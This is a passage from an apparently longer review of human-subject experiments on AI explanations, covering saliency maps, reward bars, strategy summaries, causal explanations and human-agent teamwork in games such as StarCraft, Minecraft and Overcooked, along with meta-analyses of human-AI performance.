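Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help even with debugging. They trained classifiers to rely on *spurious* cues, which appear with a label in the training pictures but have no real connection to it. For example, they trained a classifier to estimate age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Their other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

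To check whether a classifier relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that lacked it. They counted the classifier as faulty if this switched its answer to the cue's associated label in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if this happened in less than 10% of cases for every cue. They could then compare the saliency maps of faulty and normal classifiers.

If an engineer already suspects the tag, she can make a map for an X-ray that has one and see whether the map highlights it. This worked for the tag and the stripes, but less well for the blur. If she doesn't suspect the tag, she may look only at X-rays without one, and maps of those didn't reliably distinguish faulty classifiers from normal ones. The maps could also give false alarms by highlighting a cue that a normal classifier didn't use.

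Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. Saliency maps didn't help either group detect the fault. Of the two other types of explanation tested, only one helped, and only when people had been warned and the cue was visible. That method measures how much the classifier depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

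These results weaken the argument that a saliency map can point to something nobody has named yet. For a map to reveal that the hospital robot turns back from wet floors, someone would have to look at a picture with a wet floor in it and realise that the water was the reason for the highlight.

Müller is more favourable, concluding that saliency maps are a valuable tool for finding biases. She even counts this study in their favour, because people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased AI, although they didn't reject it entirely. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. The results for huskies and wolves suggest a way to reconcile these views. In that experiment, the cue was visible and people saw it repeatedly, so they could learn it from the maps. An engineer who looks at a few dozen X-rays may never see one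 with the relevant tag.

An attribution can also miss a cue that is present in every example. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a test in which researchers randomly labeled written reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative.

Only these words could now reveal the label, and since the model labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, it must have used them. The 2021 paper then examined the model's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word and which people sometimes read as an explanation. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words, so an engineer who relied on the weights would have overlooked the only words that revealed the label.

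### Highlighted text

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) studied highlighting for language models. An AI answered questions about short passages, and 136 people used different kinds of explanation to judge its answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw the passage with words highlighted by an attribution method, and others saw words highlighted by people in an earlier part of the study. The study also included written explanations, some by ChatGPT, and control groups with no explanation.

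People found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations tended to do better. An attribution method called integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who used it had the highest average score. Perhaps its poor highlights gave them less reason to accept a wrong answer.

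Distrust was a good strategy here because the AI was wrong half of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, accepting every answer would have given a score of 95%, and the more trusting people might well have done better than the others. But the study shows that an explanation's popularity is a poor measure of its usefulness.

### Why a plausible highlight misleads

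People seem to judge a saliency map largely by whether it covers the right object. In an example from *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), a person sees that the highlight fits a beagle on a lawn well enough and decides that the classifier will predict "beagle", when it may predict "grass". In the paper's experiment, people more readily accepted highlights that spilled over the edge of an object than highlights that covered too little of it. A map that covers the dog and part of the lawn may therefore look fine even if the classifier is relying on the lawn.

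Müller reports that people tend to infer that the AI is right when a map highlights an informative area. But a classifier can base its prediction on the dog in a photograph and still get the breed wrong. This happened in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who altered dog photographs to fool the classifier. The heatmaps often covered a broad part of the dog's body without showing a feature that distinguishes its breed, and people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the wrong label.

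The result is overreliance, and a better-looking map can make it worse. In one study that Müller describes, well-placed highlights led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. In another, saliency maps made people agree more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones. People may also overlook whatever the map leaves unmarked, as chess players did in a third study.

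Maps also take effort to read. Müller found studies in which they slowed down or overloaded people, experts as well as laypeople. A nurse with only a few seconds might do better without a map.

People may sometimes get nothing from the map. People estimating ages from photographs of faces did as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. Presumably they already knew where to look and had trouble judging age from wrinkles.

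Highlighting is more likely to help when the hard part is finding something. In older research on visual inspection, marking the right place consistently helped people find a target, while marking the wrong place made them miss it. Müller had to exclude the studies that tested saliency maps this way because they didn't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI's answer. If a hospital robot dropped a vial, a highlight on its camera picture might well help the nurse find it. But he would be using the robot to help him search, and the highlight wouldn't need to explain the robot's behaviour.

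### One picture and one decision

Müller excluded videos and interactive games from her review, so its results concern AI systems that make one decision about one picture. A classifier like this has no next step to predict and no plan that could change. The experiments therefore could not test whether people knew the AI's goal or could coordinate their own work with the AI's.

The person in these experiments can also see the same picture as the AI, so someone who doubts the label "wolf" can look at the animal. The nurse usually can't see the corridor, so he has more to gain from an explanation and less chance of catching a false one. Experiments with photographs may therefore underestimate both the value of a good explanation and the harm of a bad one.

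The study by Colin and colleagues also differs in duration, since its participants needed about five to eight minutes, while a nurse might work with the same robot for years. He might come to rely on the maps so much that he stopped checking.

These experiments also leave out how a mistake can change what happens next. Accepting a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph. But if the nurse misreads a highlight and walks to the pharmacy, the robot may bring the insulin to an empty desk, leaving them both with a new problem to solve.

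## Experiments in which people watch an agent and predict it

When an agent plays a game, researchers can stop the game and ask people what the agent will do next. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) with 124 people at Oregon State University who had no training in AI.

The agent had learned to play a simple strategy game by trial and error. It controlled a tank in the middle of a map, with forts, towns and other objects around it, and on each turn it had to attack one of them. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

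Each person went through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, gave their reasons, and then saw what it did. A control group saw nothing more. A second group also saw saliency maps of the decision, a third saw *reward bars*, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked.

### How reward bars work

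An agent like this estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A single number per action shows which one the agent prefers, but not why. With *reward decomposition*, the agent learns a separate estimate for each kind of reward and adds them up. If Q(s, a) is the total for action a in state s, then

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a),

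where each term covers one kind of reward. The screen shows each term as a bar.

Suppose the hospital robot had learned this way, with three kinds of reward. These numbers are invented:

| Expected reward from | Short corridor | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering on time | +50 | +35 |
| Bumping into things | −30 | −2 |
| Using the battery | −4 | −9 |
| Total | 16 | 24 |

The nurse could tell from the totals only that the robot rates the long route 8 points higher. The separate bars show that the robot expects to arrive later and use more charge on that route, and that it accepts both to avoid a collision.

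The bars have an advantage over a commentary written afterwards, because the robot actually chooses by adding up these numbers. But the bars don't show why it expects a collision. Either a parked bed or a smeared lens could produce the −30. Someone also has to divide the reward into sensible kinds before training starts.

Anderson and colleagues used six kinds of reward, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Their program made the saliency maps by perturbing whole objects rather than pixels, for example by turning an enemy into an ally or a large fort into a small one.

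### Describing the agent and predicting it

The researchers graded people's descriptions against four facts about the agent, each worth 25%: it behaved consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies rather than allies, and preferred large, healthy targets. People could gain a little credit for finer points and lose a little for errors.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over the control group. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, with everyone who did not, and people who saw the bars scored significantly higher (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of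 .05 (p = .086).

Vocabulary may partly explain the result for reward bars. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and "it tries to maximise its score" was worth a quarter of the marks. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars.

It is harder to earn marks for a prediction by repeating a label, and the predictions gave a much less tidy result. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, analysed them one decision at a time:

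| Decisions | Situation | Who predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | The choice was fairly obvious | At least 75% of the control group |
| 6, 9, 11 | The simplest reasoning often worked | The control group did best, and people with both explanations did worst |
| 3, 4, 7 | There was an enemy tank on the map | The two groups with reward bars did best |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | At most 25% of any group |

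No group improved over the session, and each of the four groups did best at several decisions. The researchers conclude that reward bars helped people describe the agent, but that it remains unclear whether the bars helped people predict it.

The sixth decision shows how extra information could make the agent harder to predict. One person in the control group correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the targets' health, and predicted wrongly.

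People with both explanations had 24 reward bars on the screen, with five saliency maps for each bar. Although they had eight minutes for almost every decision, they ran out of time on 17, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. They may have had too many maps, rather than been slowed by the combination of explanations. They could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only saliency maps saw one.

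Reward bars also changed what people based their predictions on. People who had seen the bars often predicted a move by imagining the next set of bars. Those who had only the bars mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group, and none of them correctly predicted the tenth decision, where the agent's own health may have mattered. A nurse with a similar display might learn to predict the display and pay less attention to the corridor.

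### Who noticed the agent's fault

The agent also had a fault. It predicted heavy losses from harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although after training it seemed to attack allies only when it had no other choice. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and attribute it to how the agent learned.

During training the agent sometimes moved at random, to find out what worked, and so it sometimes hit an ally. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for each kind of reward towards

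R + γQ(s′, a′),

where R is the reward it had just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is its next action, which might again be random. The discount γ was 0.9, so each further turn counted for a little less. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance on every future turn of hitting an ally, at a cost of 100 points. It then expects to lose 5 points a turn, and if the game goes on indefinitely the discounted losses add up to 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 points. When training ends, the random moves stop, but the estimate of −45 remains.

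All eight participants who noticed this fault had seen reward bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 256. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, throwing itself into what the researchers call "suicide" missions, and 10 of them had seen saliency maps. This second finding is much weaker, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers coded 18 points, and both findings come from the four where the groups differed in an interesting way, so chance may have played a larger part than these odds suggest.

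Unsurprisingly, people needed the bars to see the fault. If the same 45 points come off every action, the agent's preferences don't change, so nobody could find the fault by watching the agent play.

These findings make it hard to sort explanations into one kind for engineers and another for partners. Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain and lose, which is close to what a partner wants to know, yet they exposed a bug. Saliency maps, the standard example of a debugging tool, may have helped people anticipate a change in the agent's behaviour. This supports defining the two kinds by how they are used. An engineer could start from the strange −45 and look for its cause. A teammate could learn from the same display that destroying enemy tanks isn't one of the agent's goals, since none of the six kinds of reward was for that.

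But the eight people found only a symptom. To find the cause, the researchers had to examine the learning algorithm, which no participant could see. Saliency maps also had better results in a task closer to debugging. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues in which the maps helped people without AI expertise pick out agents that had learned to rely on "hint pixels" added to the picture and to ignore the rest of the game.

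### Summaries of important moments

A person who watches an agent for a few minutes sees mostly routine behaviour. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested *strategy summaries*, short videos of an agent's most important moments, with and without saliency maps.

Their program measured the importance of a moment by the gap between the agent's two highest estimates:

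importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

A moment is unimportant if the hospital robot rates two doors at 24 and 23, because either will do, but important if it rates them at 24 and 3, because the wrong door would be much worse. The program picked the moments with the largest gaps between ratings, skipped any too similar to one it had already picked, and added a little of the play before and after each.

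The researchers trained three agents to play Pacman. One had the game's normal rewards, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and a third had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The researchers showed 133 people, recruited online, either important or random moments of play, with or without green saliency maps. The participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player.

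| Video | Score for choosing objects | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, people who saw important moments did significantly better in both tasks than people who saw random ones. With maps, they did significantly better only at choosing objects. Adding maps did not significantly improve results in any comparison, and the largest gain, from 54% to 65%, had a p-value of .062. Among people who saw random moments, those with maps did considerably worse at choosing objects than those without, but Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the scores, so they did not test whether this drop was significant.

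The written descriptions were slightly better when people saw maps with important moments (p = .088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pacman. People who saw important moments were better at working out the agents' goals. The maps didn't help with this, even though the researchers had built the three agents to differ in their goals. We would expect this if the theoretical objection to highlighting is right, and the result is probably the most direct evidence for that objection in these experiments.

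Some of the trouble came from these particular maps. They moved and changed as the video played, and checks on the method showed that they hardly varied with the agent's choice of action. People mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought that an agent with widely scattered attention must be considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned what was important.

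Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heatmaps may be more suitable for debugging than for end users. They base this partly on the finding that participants with AI experience did better at choosing between agents when they had heatmaps. Only 17 such participants did that task, four or five in each group, so this is very weak evidence.

Participants in this study did not have to predict the agent's next move. The paper cites two earlier studies in which people predicted an agent's actions from examples, and did better when the method of choosing examples matched the way people generalise from them. It also reports that Iyer and colleagues asked people to predict an agent using saliency maps and found no clear advantage.

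A strategy summary is a well-chosen set of examples, much like the positions from which the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts. It contains no explanation in the ordinary sense. A new nurse might learn more about the robot from five clips of it at blocked doors and busy junctions than from an hour of it rolling down empty corridors.

### Explaining an action by what it leads to

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations that connect an action to a goal. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack each other.

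A person first draws a diagram of what affects what. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. While the agent trains, the program learns the strength of each link. To explain an action, the program gives the action's immediate effect and the goal at the end of the chain, and leaves out the steps in between.

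To answer a question such as "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the agent's one supply depot with the three it calculates would be best to have before building barracks. It then answers that the agent needs more depots to meet its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The study had 120 participants, recruited online and divided equally among four groups. They watched five clips of the agent playing and, depending on their group, could ask why it did one thing or didn't do another. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the next action from a short list. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

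| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the main causal explanation got about five and a half of eight predictions right, and people given no explanation got just over four. The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = .006) and the group told about only one relevant variable (p = .034). People given the more detailed causal explanation did not do significantly better than either of those groups. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching.

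This is a real gain in prediction from an explanation that mentions the agent's goal. In half of the test clips, people had to work out the agent's behaviour by combining what they had learned from different clips, and they did only slightly worse on these. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues think people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player.

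These explanations may not be faithful. The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the causal model describes the game and not the agent's policy, so it shows why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. This may have mattered little for the StarCraft agent, because a program that used only the learned links predicted the agent's actions 94.7% of the time. The figure was about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, so the same kind of explanation might sound just as sensible for the walker but be a poor guide to its next step.

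The follow-up replaces the missing part with a small decision tree that imitates the agent's choices. It also adds a prediction of a later action that the present one makes possible, as in "it is building barracks so that it can train soldiers". The idea came from a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the StarCraft agent. They mentioned actions and features of the game most often, and future actions came third. These people had just been asked to predict the agent's next action, so they were already thinking ahead. Still, *next step* is also on the list of things a partner needs, and according to the researchers' own table, none of the eleven earlier methods supplied it.

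### Judging a rescue robot's plans

In two small studies, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the partner's understanding of the situation. Both studies used maps of a damaged building with rubble in some corridors.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's out-of-date map. When told only to show that the plan would work and was the best one, most people marked every difference between their map and the teammate's. When also asked to use as little information as possible, most marked the smallest set of corrections that made the plan look best. So people can explain plans the way the theory recommends, but they don't seem to do it unless they need to be brief.

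Many people also added their own notes. More of them agreed that corrections were necessary than agreed that they were enough. Some weighed different routes against each other, and some addressed the alternative they thought their teammate would have in mind. Others left out corrections that a teammate could infer. For example, someone who has just watched the robot drive through a corridor doesn't need to be told that it is clear.

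In the second study, 27 people played the commander in the mock rescue task. They saw a plan drawn on their own map, which might be wrong, and decided whether the plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also ask for corrections, which lost them 5 points, or skip the map without losing any.

After seeing corrections, people usually gave the right answer. Some received only the corrections that concerned actions in the plan. On several maps, these corrections showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best, and people generally recognised this. In the questionnaire, most people agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. People seemed to fall into two groups, a cautious one that often asked for corrections and another that took more chances.

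The results support the modest conclusion that people can read a correction to a map and use it to judge a route. Chakraborti and colleagues had no group without explanations and report no significance tests. Whenever a participant received a full set of corrections or a smallest sufficient one, the correct answer was that the plan was the best one, so someone inclined to believe the robot would have done well on those maps. The researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't be carried out but never included such a plan, so the study couldn't show whether an explanation might make a bad plan look good.

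The commanders also judged only plans the robot had already made. It would have been interesting to give them the next task and ask which route the robot would take, since a person with a corrected map should be able to predict it.

### Predicting an agent and working with it

Klein and colleagues list mutual predictability as a basic requirement of joint activity, so an explanation that improves prediction should have some value for a team. The causal explanations did improve prediction in one game. But an average over many predictions gives obvious moves and surprising ones the same weight, and a partner mostly needs help with the surprising ones. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, no group predicted the agent's strangest choices better than chance.

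People in both experiments that asked for a next move had no explanation of the move they were predicting, as in the test by Colin and colleagues. The nurse, however, would see "bed in corridor" as the robot turned, while he was busy with other work. The participants had nothing to do except watch the agent, and they lost at most a few points for a wrong guess.

Participants also chose their predictions from a short list. The tank could attack only the few objects on its map, and the StarCraft players picked from three descriptions. A language-model agent that is booking a trip might search again, ask a question, compare prices or buy the ticket. If a researcher narrows these possibilities to three options, the researcher has already done part of the prediction for the participants.

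Suppose a person controlled a second tank in the game that Anderson and colleagues designed. If she knew that the agent ignores enemy tanks while there is anything else to attack, she could deal with the tanks herself and save a friendly city. Someone who only watches could use the same knowledge only to predict a few more moves correctly. The player could also predict every move the agent makes and still waste her own turn by attacking the same fort as the agent.

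## Experiments in which people work with an agent

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* tested how well people understood an agent and how well they worked with it. Its two experiments were set in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things from blocks.

### Building a house in Minecraft

A person and an agent had to build a house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. Only the person could build. The agent could chop wood, mine stone, make tools and planks, and leave the results in a shared chest. It guessed from the person's behaviour whether they were building, chopping or crafting, and then chose its next job.

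These choices came from two decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Each led to an answer after at most two questions. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot with 30 people, to make sure the agent was helpful.

The researchers compared three displays. One had no explanation, one had a status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one showed the agent's decision tree with the active branch highlighted. With all three, people could also see the game from the agent's point of view.

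In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked multiple-choice questions about the three levels of situation awareness. People did equally well with all three displays on questions about what was happening, probably because they could see both players' screens. The displays did make a difference to understanding and prediction, and later to building:

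| Compared with no explanation | Understanding the agent's decisions | Predicting the agent | Building time of less skilled players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status message | Better | No significant gain | Faster |
| Decision tree | Better, and better than the status message | Better | No significant gain |

The last column comes from the second study, in which 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house themselves. They built it first alone and then three times with the agent, once with each display. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

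Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with either no explanation or the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display covered both the agent's choice of job and its guess about what they were doing than when it covered only the choice.

The tree gave people the best understanding when they watched, but it didn't save them any time when they had to build a house. Part of the gain in understanding may have come from the questions, because some were about which facts the agent took into account, and the tree listed those facts.

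The benefit of status messages is more surprising, because a novice could have looked at the agent's screen and seen it chopping birch. But reading three words takes less effort than watching the screen. An explanation takes attention to read, but it can save more if it replaces something that takes longer to watch.

People's ratings of the agent didn't match its effect on their work. Novices and experts, taken together, rated the agent with the tree as a better teammate, closer to them and more intelligent than the agent without explanations.

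The study was small, and a benefit found among 13 people needs to be replicated. The researchers also divided people into novices and experts only after seeing their solo times. The trees were small enough to fit in a corner of the screen, but a tree for an agent that has learned its own policy is unlikely to be that small.

### Changing the agent's rules

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used trees that an agent had learned by trial and error. The task came from Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game that many researchers use to study teamwork. Two cooks share a kitchen, and both score points when either delivers a soup.

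The study had 50 participants in five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more. The groups differed in what happened between rounds:

- People in one group saw the agent's tree and could edit it.
- In another, the agent retrained itself for five minutes on the person's recent play, and the person then saw the new tree.
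- A third group saw a tree that never changed.
- A fourth group worked with the same unchanging agent but never saw its tree.
- The last group worked with a neural network that had trained with a varied set of simulated partners.

Comparing the third and fourth groups tests the effect of explanation most directly, because only the display differed. Paleja and colleagues found no improvement in score from seeing the tree. With ten people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large benefit. There may also have been little to learn from the trees, which had just two or three possible outcomes after simplification.

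In the kitchen with mixed soups, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it. The group that could edit the tree also improved over the four rounds, as did the group whose agent retrained itself. No group improved significantly in the other kitchen.

This suggests that a partner may need to change what the agent does more than they need to understand it. Klein and colleagues had already listed being able to redirect a partner as a requirement of joint activity. But not everyone enjoyed repairing the agent between rounds, and some rated the editor as good while others rated it as poor. In the kitchen with mixed soups, people who already knew about decision trees improved more.

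The neural network earned the highest scores overall, although its lead over the editable tree wasn't significant in the kitchen with mixed soups. The network already played better than the tree before people worked with either. In that kitchen, it averaged 295 points with its simulated training partner, while the tree averaged 171. The network's higher scores with people therefore don't show that people work better with an agent they can't understand.

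But even the network did not find the best way of working together. Two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408 in the same kitchen, about a third more than two that worked separately, and none of the human teams came close to that score.

Paleja and colleagues also describe a game with an agent from an earlier study. The person put an onion on the counter for the agent to collect, an efficient way to share the work. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the person copied the agent's strategy of fetching and carrying everything alone, the team scored 40. An explanation could have helped the person learn sooner that the agent couldn't handle hand-overs, but it couldn't have given the agent that ability.

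### An announced intention that changes

Participants in that study looked at the tree between rounds, when they had nothing else to do. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) instead tested short messages shown during play. The Overcooked agent had a manager that chose among twelve jobs, such as picking up an onion, and another part that carried out the movements. The messages reported the manager's choice, for example "I want to put onion in pot".

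In a pilot, people found a continuous stream of messages overwhelming. The final version therefore sent a message only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent began a new job, and it waited at least six seconds between messages. Of the 38 participants, 14 received no messages, 14 received them as text and 10 heard them spoken. Everyone played four rounds of 80 seconds.

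People without messages scored 125.0 points on average, and people with messages scored 114.2. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .136), and the researchers acknowledge that the study was too small. If messages really changed scores by this much, groups of this size would show a significant difference only about 30% of the time. The reported figures are compatible with messages lowering the average score by up to about 25 points or raising it by up to about 4. So the experiment gives no reason to think the messages helped, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

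Scores rose by 11.2 points a round with spoken messages, 8.0 with text and 5.4 without messages. These differences weren't significant either (p = .236). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But they describe the final scores as equivalent, and a group that improves faster to reach the same score must have started lower. The messages may simply have lowered people's scores at first.

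A more basic problem was that the manager chose a job again at every step of the game and sometimes switched halfway through, so the agent announced one job and did another. Fernandes and Sardinha think this may be why people who heard the messages tended to trust the agent less, but the difference in trust wasn't significant and they didn't test this explanation.

Suppose the agent says it will put an onion in the pot. The person leaves the onion to the agent and fetches a plate for the finished soup. The agent then decides to fetch a plate too, so both cooks are holding plates and the pot is still missing an onion. Without the message, the person might have picked up the onion to be safe.

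The message was faithful because it correctly reported what the manager had chosen at that moment. But a partner also needs the intention to last long enough to act on. If the agent changes its intention a second later, an engineer reading the log afterwards loses nothing, because the log records the change too, whereas the person has already walked across the kitchen because of the first message.

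A designer could make the agent keep to an announced job unless something important changes, and report the change when it happens. This might make the agent less efficient, because it would sometimes finish a job that was no longer the best one. Limiting messages makes outdated announcements a bigger problem. With a gap of six seconds between messages, the agent could drop an announced job and be unable to correct the announcement for several seconds.

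### Advice with an explanation attached

In most experiments on people and AI, the AI recommends an answer and the person decides whether to accept it. This requires less coordination than working together in a shared kitchen.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people to answer 14 multiple-choice questions about short stories, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Five of the suggestions were wrong. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, including decision trees, similar past cases and scores for the importance of each feature, and an eighth group saw no explanation.

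People rated some explanations as much clearer than others. The highest-rated kind described the second most likely answer and how the story would have to change for that answer to be the best. It averaged 177 out of 210 points on a questionnaire, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for a table of the answers' probabilities.

But Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, speed, trust or willingness to accept the agent's suggestions. People who rated the explanations higher did answer slightly more accurately, but the correlation was 0.15, so ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

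The design gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers wrote them by hand, and when the suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. They also told participants that a different agent was giving advice each time, so participants could not learn what a particular agent tended to get wrong, which someone working with an agent long term would want to know.

In the 2021 study *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. People judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations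 made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, as saliency maps did in some of the experiments with photographs.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, analysed 106 experiments. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this result.

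An earlier meta-analysis, by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, focused on explanations. People did better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but the researchers found no additional benefit over an AI that gave only its predictions. A company that compared its explainable system with unaided staff could therefore wrongly credit the explanations for a real improvement.

Most of the experiments in these analyses tested advice, so they say little about whether explanations help people share a job with an agent.

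### Planning together

Explanations have a clearer purpose when the person and the AI each have information the other lacks. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), people planned a family's afternoon, which was too short for every activity. The person knew how many points each activity was worth, and the planning program could determine which activities would fit together.

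The program explained its plans in terms of conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that can't all be met, but dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. A correction is a set of goals to give up so that all the others become possible, with none given up unnecessarily. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and dinner are at the same time. Dinner and the match are in conflict, and dropping either one is a correction. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the parent should drop dinner, but the program can't work this out because it doesn't have the point values.

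The real task had 19 goals and 224 conflicts, and people had 15 minutes. Of the 131 participants, 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers. The other 66 could ask questions in their own words, and a language model translated between them and the program. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the best plans people found:

| | Fixed questions and answers | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
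| Average points, out of a possible 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Share who found the best plan | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in points wasn't significant, but people in the conversation group rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans. They also asked half as many questions, though one question in conversation could trigger several queries to the program. Conversation seems to have made the information easier to get without making the plans much better.

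The study had no group without explanations because an earlier experiment had found that explaining conflicts worked better than not explaining them. These explanations give people information they lack, which they can use immediately to choose a different plan.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people had to correct a plan for several language-model agents. One agent wrote code, another did mathematics, a third searched the web, and a fourth handled common-sense questions. The plan appeared as a diagram of steps, and people could open each step to see its inputs, its result and a record of how the agent had reached that result. The 13 participants worked at an industry research lab, and most of them used language models constantly.

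Each person used two versions of the system. With the basic version, they could edit steps by hand or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced version could also rewrite a selected part of the plan, or merge and split steps automatically. People reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the advanced one, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. They reported less mental effort when they edited the diagram with the advanced tools. Both versions showed the plan, so the study didn't test whether seeing it helped.

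Participants in the study checked the agent's work less as the long session went on. Early on, they redid calculations and opened the intermediate results. Later they got tired, accepted answers that looked plausible, and largely stopped reading the record of each step, though it was still available. He and colleagues report that trust in the automatic tools rose as checking declined, but the size of that rise is uncertain because their point of comparison was an earlier question about trust in language models generally. The decline in checking is a concern for anyone who relies on a person to catch an agent's mistakes.

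One participant asked to see what had changed after each revision. Someone who had already checked a ten-step plan would then need to check only the new steps.

### Why explanations didn't help more

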